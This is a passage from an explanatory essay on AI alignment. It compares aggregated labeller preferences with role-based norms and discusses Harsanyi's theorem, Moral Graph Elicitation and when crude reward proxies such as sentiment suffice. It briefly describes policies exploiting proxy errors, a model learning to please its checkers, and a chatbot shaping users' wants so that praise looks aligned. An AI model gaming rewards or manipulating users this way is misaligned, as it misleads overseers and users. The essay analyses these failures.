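| Demeaning joke | 1 | Last | 140 | 210 |
| Harmless joke | 2 | 1 | 130 | 230 |
| Dull reply | 3 | 2 | 30 | 130 |
| Duller reply | 4 | 3 | – | 30 |

The demeaning joke wins at first, but the harmless joke wins once the developers add another boring reply to the data, even though nobody has changed their mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other rules, such as giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, or giving some people a veto. If the minority has a veto, the demeaning joke loses with or without the extra reply. But choosing who gets a veto is a moral decision, which the developers can't derive from the labels.

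Participatory methods can collect more than votes from the public. Edelman and colleagues describe one, Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what a good adviser would pay attention to, and people on both sides of the abortion debate may agree on kindness or support. Asking for preferences would split the participants, and asking for principles would bring out slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

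This is a good answer to the question of whose norms to use, but after a long conversation with a language model, it is hard to separate what people think from the model's suggestions that they accepted. Edelman and colleagues themselves identify this weakness in other methods. Once the participants have agreed on kindness, somebody also still has to measure whether a reply is kind.

### Preferences or standards?

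After deciding whom to ask, developers must decide whether to ask what people want or what they think is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the view that a system is aligned if it satisfies people's preferences. They argue that people form preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone values but has no authority of its own. They think a system should instead follow standards that suit its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For example, a good assistant might try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone, whatever the user wants at that moment.

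They also observe that much "preference" data records how labellers applied a standard, rather than what they preferred. The labellers in OpenAI's 2019 experiment picked the happier story because the instructions told them to, and a labeller who preferred tragedies would have picked the same one. Labellers who choose the less harmful of two replies are also applying a standard.

Even when labellers apply the right standard, their comparisons only rank two replies and don't record whether either is acceptable, which is what a norm usually determines. Kirk and colleagues note that most projects don't let labellers reject every reply, which they think could be a particular problem when judging harm. If both replies are cruel, labellers choose the milder one, and the reward model learns to give that reply a higher score. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that training on human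 feedback treats deep moral commitments and passing tastes in the same way.

The opposing view is that people's informed preferences, added together, are the only legitimate guide. Its main premise is that nobody has the authority to overrule what people would want if they knew the facts. A developer who consults "standards" instead will tend to impose their own. On this view, flattery is a problem only because users are badly informed. Someone who enjoys being told they were right might prefer frank advice after learning that flattery makes people less willing to repair a friendship.

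A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the view mathematical support. Suppose that each person's preferences obey the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty, that the AI system's do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities (numbers that represent how strongly each person prefers each outcome):

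$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial judge should choose as if they were equally likely to be anyone.

Harsanyi's theorem is valid, so critics have to reject a premise or deny that it applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences are complete enough for a utility function, and that anyone can compare utility between people without a further moral judgement. They also question whether the theorem applies, because it most naturally concerns what is good for each person, whereas labellers' choices often concern whether a reply meets a standard. The theorem does not justify adding up such judgements about standards.

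Identifying "informed" preferences, or what people would want under good conditions, is also difficult. Someone has to decide how much information is enough and which choices to exclude as products of addiction or social pressure. Edelman and colleagues argue that these decisions depend on a view of what is good for people, even though preferences were supposed to replace such a view. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form some preferences while using a system, so the system can satisfy its users by shaping what they want. For example, a chatbot that taught people to expect praise would look well aligned when it praised them.

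But the critics rely on idealised choices too. Where real agreement is impossible, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the norms people *would* agree to, and identifying these requires assumptions about fair conditions. *Position* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences and proposes a minimum standard for all systems, which includes being accurate rather than flattering. It defends this standard as what people want from AI when they reflect, which sounds much like an informed preference.

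The two sides disagree mainly about cases where many small gains add up to more than one person's serious loss. Suppose a chatbot can post a joke that gives ten colleagues one unit of enjoyment each and takes eight units from its victim. The sum is +2, so a system that adds up utilities posts the joke, even if everyone knows how the victim feels. Under the approach that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, the victim could reasonably reject a rule that allows this. A defender of preferences can answer that the rule would make all the colleagues afraid of being next, which might turn the sum negative. That answer may be correct, but it makes the victim's protection depend on how anxious her colleagues are.

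If the target is a norm, the critics have the stronger argument about what to measure, because a norm can forbid what most people would enjoy. Preferences still matter in deciding which norms a system should follow, because developers have no special authority over that choice.

Edelman and colleagues want systems to use "thick models of value", which represent values together with the reasons behind them and how they relate to one another. For example, honesty and tact can conflict when a friend shows you a bad poem. A broader value, respect for the person you are talking to, may explain when each should come first. Neither a reward that gives honesty and tact fixed weights nor a written instruction to "be honest and kind" can represent that explanation. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems. Even a thick model would need a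 way to recognise respect in a reply, and training could exploit mistakes there too.

### When is a crude proxy good enough?

Sometimes the measurable attribute is part of what the norm requires. A birthday card should be cheerful, and a reply that has to fit into a text message should be short. A sentiment score is therefore a sensible measure for a birthday card, though it would be a bad one for a letter of condolence.

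In other cases, defenders of a crude proxy must appeal to how developers use it. They can argue that no measure of a norm is perfect, but that light training on an imperfect one may still help, other rewards can cover its gaps, and people can catch the remaining mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this. They think a single numerical reward can be appropriate for a limited system doing a narrow task, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh cost against quality. Such a reward is harder to justify for advice about a family quarrel, which often involves a moral dilemma.

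Anyone making this defence first has to show that the training is light enough. That requires norm labels for the policy's own outputs at several stages of training, and collecting them is some of the work the proxy was meant to avoid.

It must also show that the combined proxies make different mistakes. If $k$ proxies each have a correlation $r$ with the norm and a correlation $c$ with each other, and all have the same spread, then their average has a correlation with the norm of

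$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,c}}$$

The table applies this to four proxies, each as good as sentiment was in the comic strip. At a given distance from the original model, there is a limit to how much a policy can raise the proxy score. The last column, based on the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved, gives the fraction of that maximum gain the policy must achieve before the target is certain to improve.

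| Proxies | Correlation with the norm | Gain needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 0.26 | 97% |
| Four, uncorrelated with each other | 0.52 | 85% |
| Four, with correlations of 0.5 | 0.33 | 94% |
| Four, with correlations of 0.9 | 0.27 | 96% |

A reward that combined happy words, a warm tone, predicted hearts and a user's mood would probably resemble the last row, because all four reward pleasantness. A measure of honesty would add more, but if the scores are averaged, a policy can still make up for dishonesty with pleasantness. Requiring a minimum honesty score prevents this, though the policy can still exploit errors in that score.

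Hume and Smith's requirements are a good guide to choosing human checkers, who should know the relevant facts and have nothing to gain from the reply. They should judge what the trained model writes, and their verdicts should stay out of the reward, because otherwise the model will learn to please them. If they find no violations in 300 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate is probably below 1%, but that still allows up to 10,000 violations a day for a chatbot that holds a million daily conversations. Random samples also include few of the users most at risk. If 2% of users are easily led into harm, only about six of the 300 conversations will involve one of them, so the checkers should seek such conversations out.

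Finally, a crude proxy has to do better than the alternatives developers can afford, which now include asking a language model whether a reply respects a stated norm. The model's verdicts are sometimes wrong, but they at least concern the reply's conduct. Low cost is therefore no longer a sufficient reason to reward sentiment in place of a norm.
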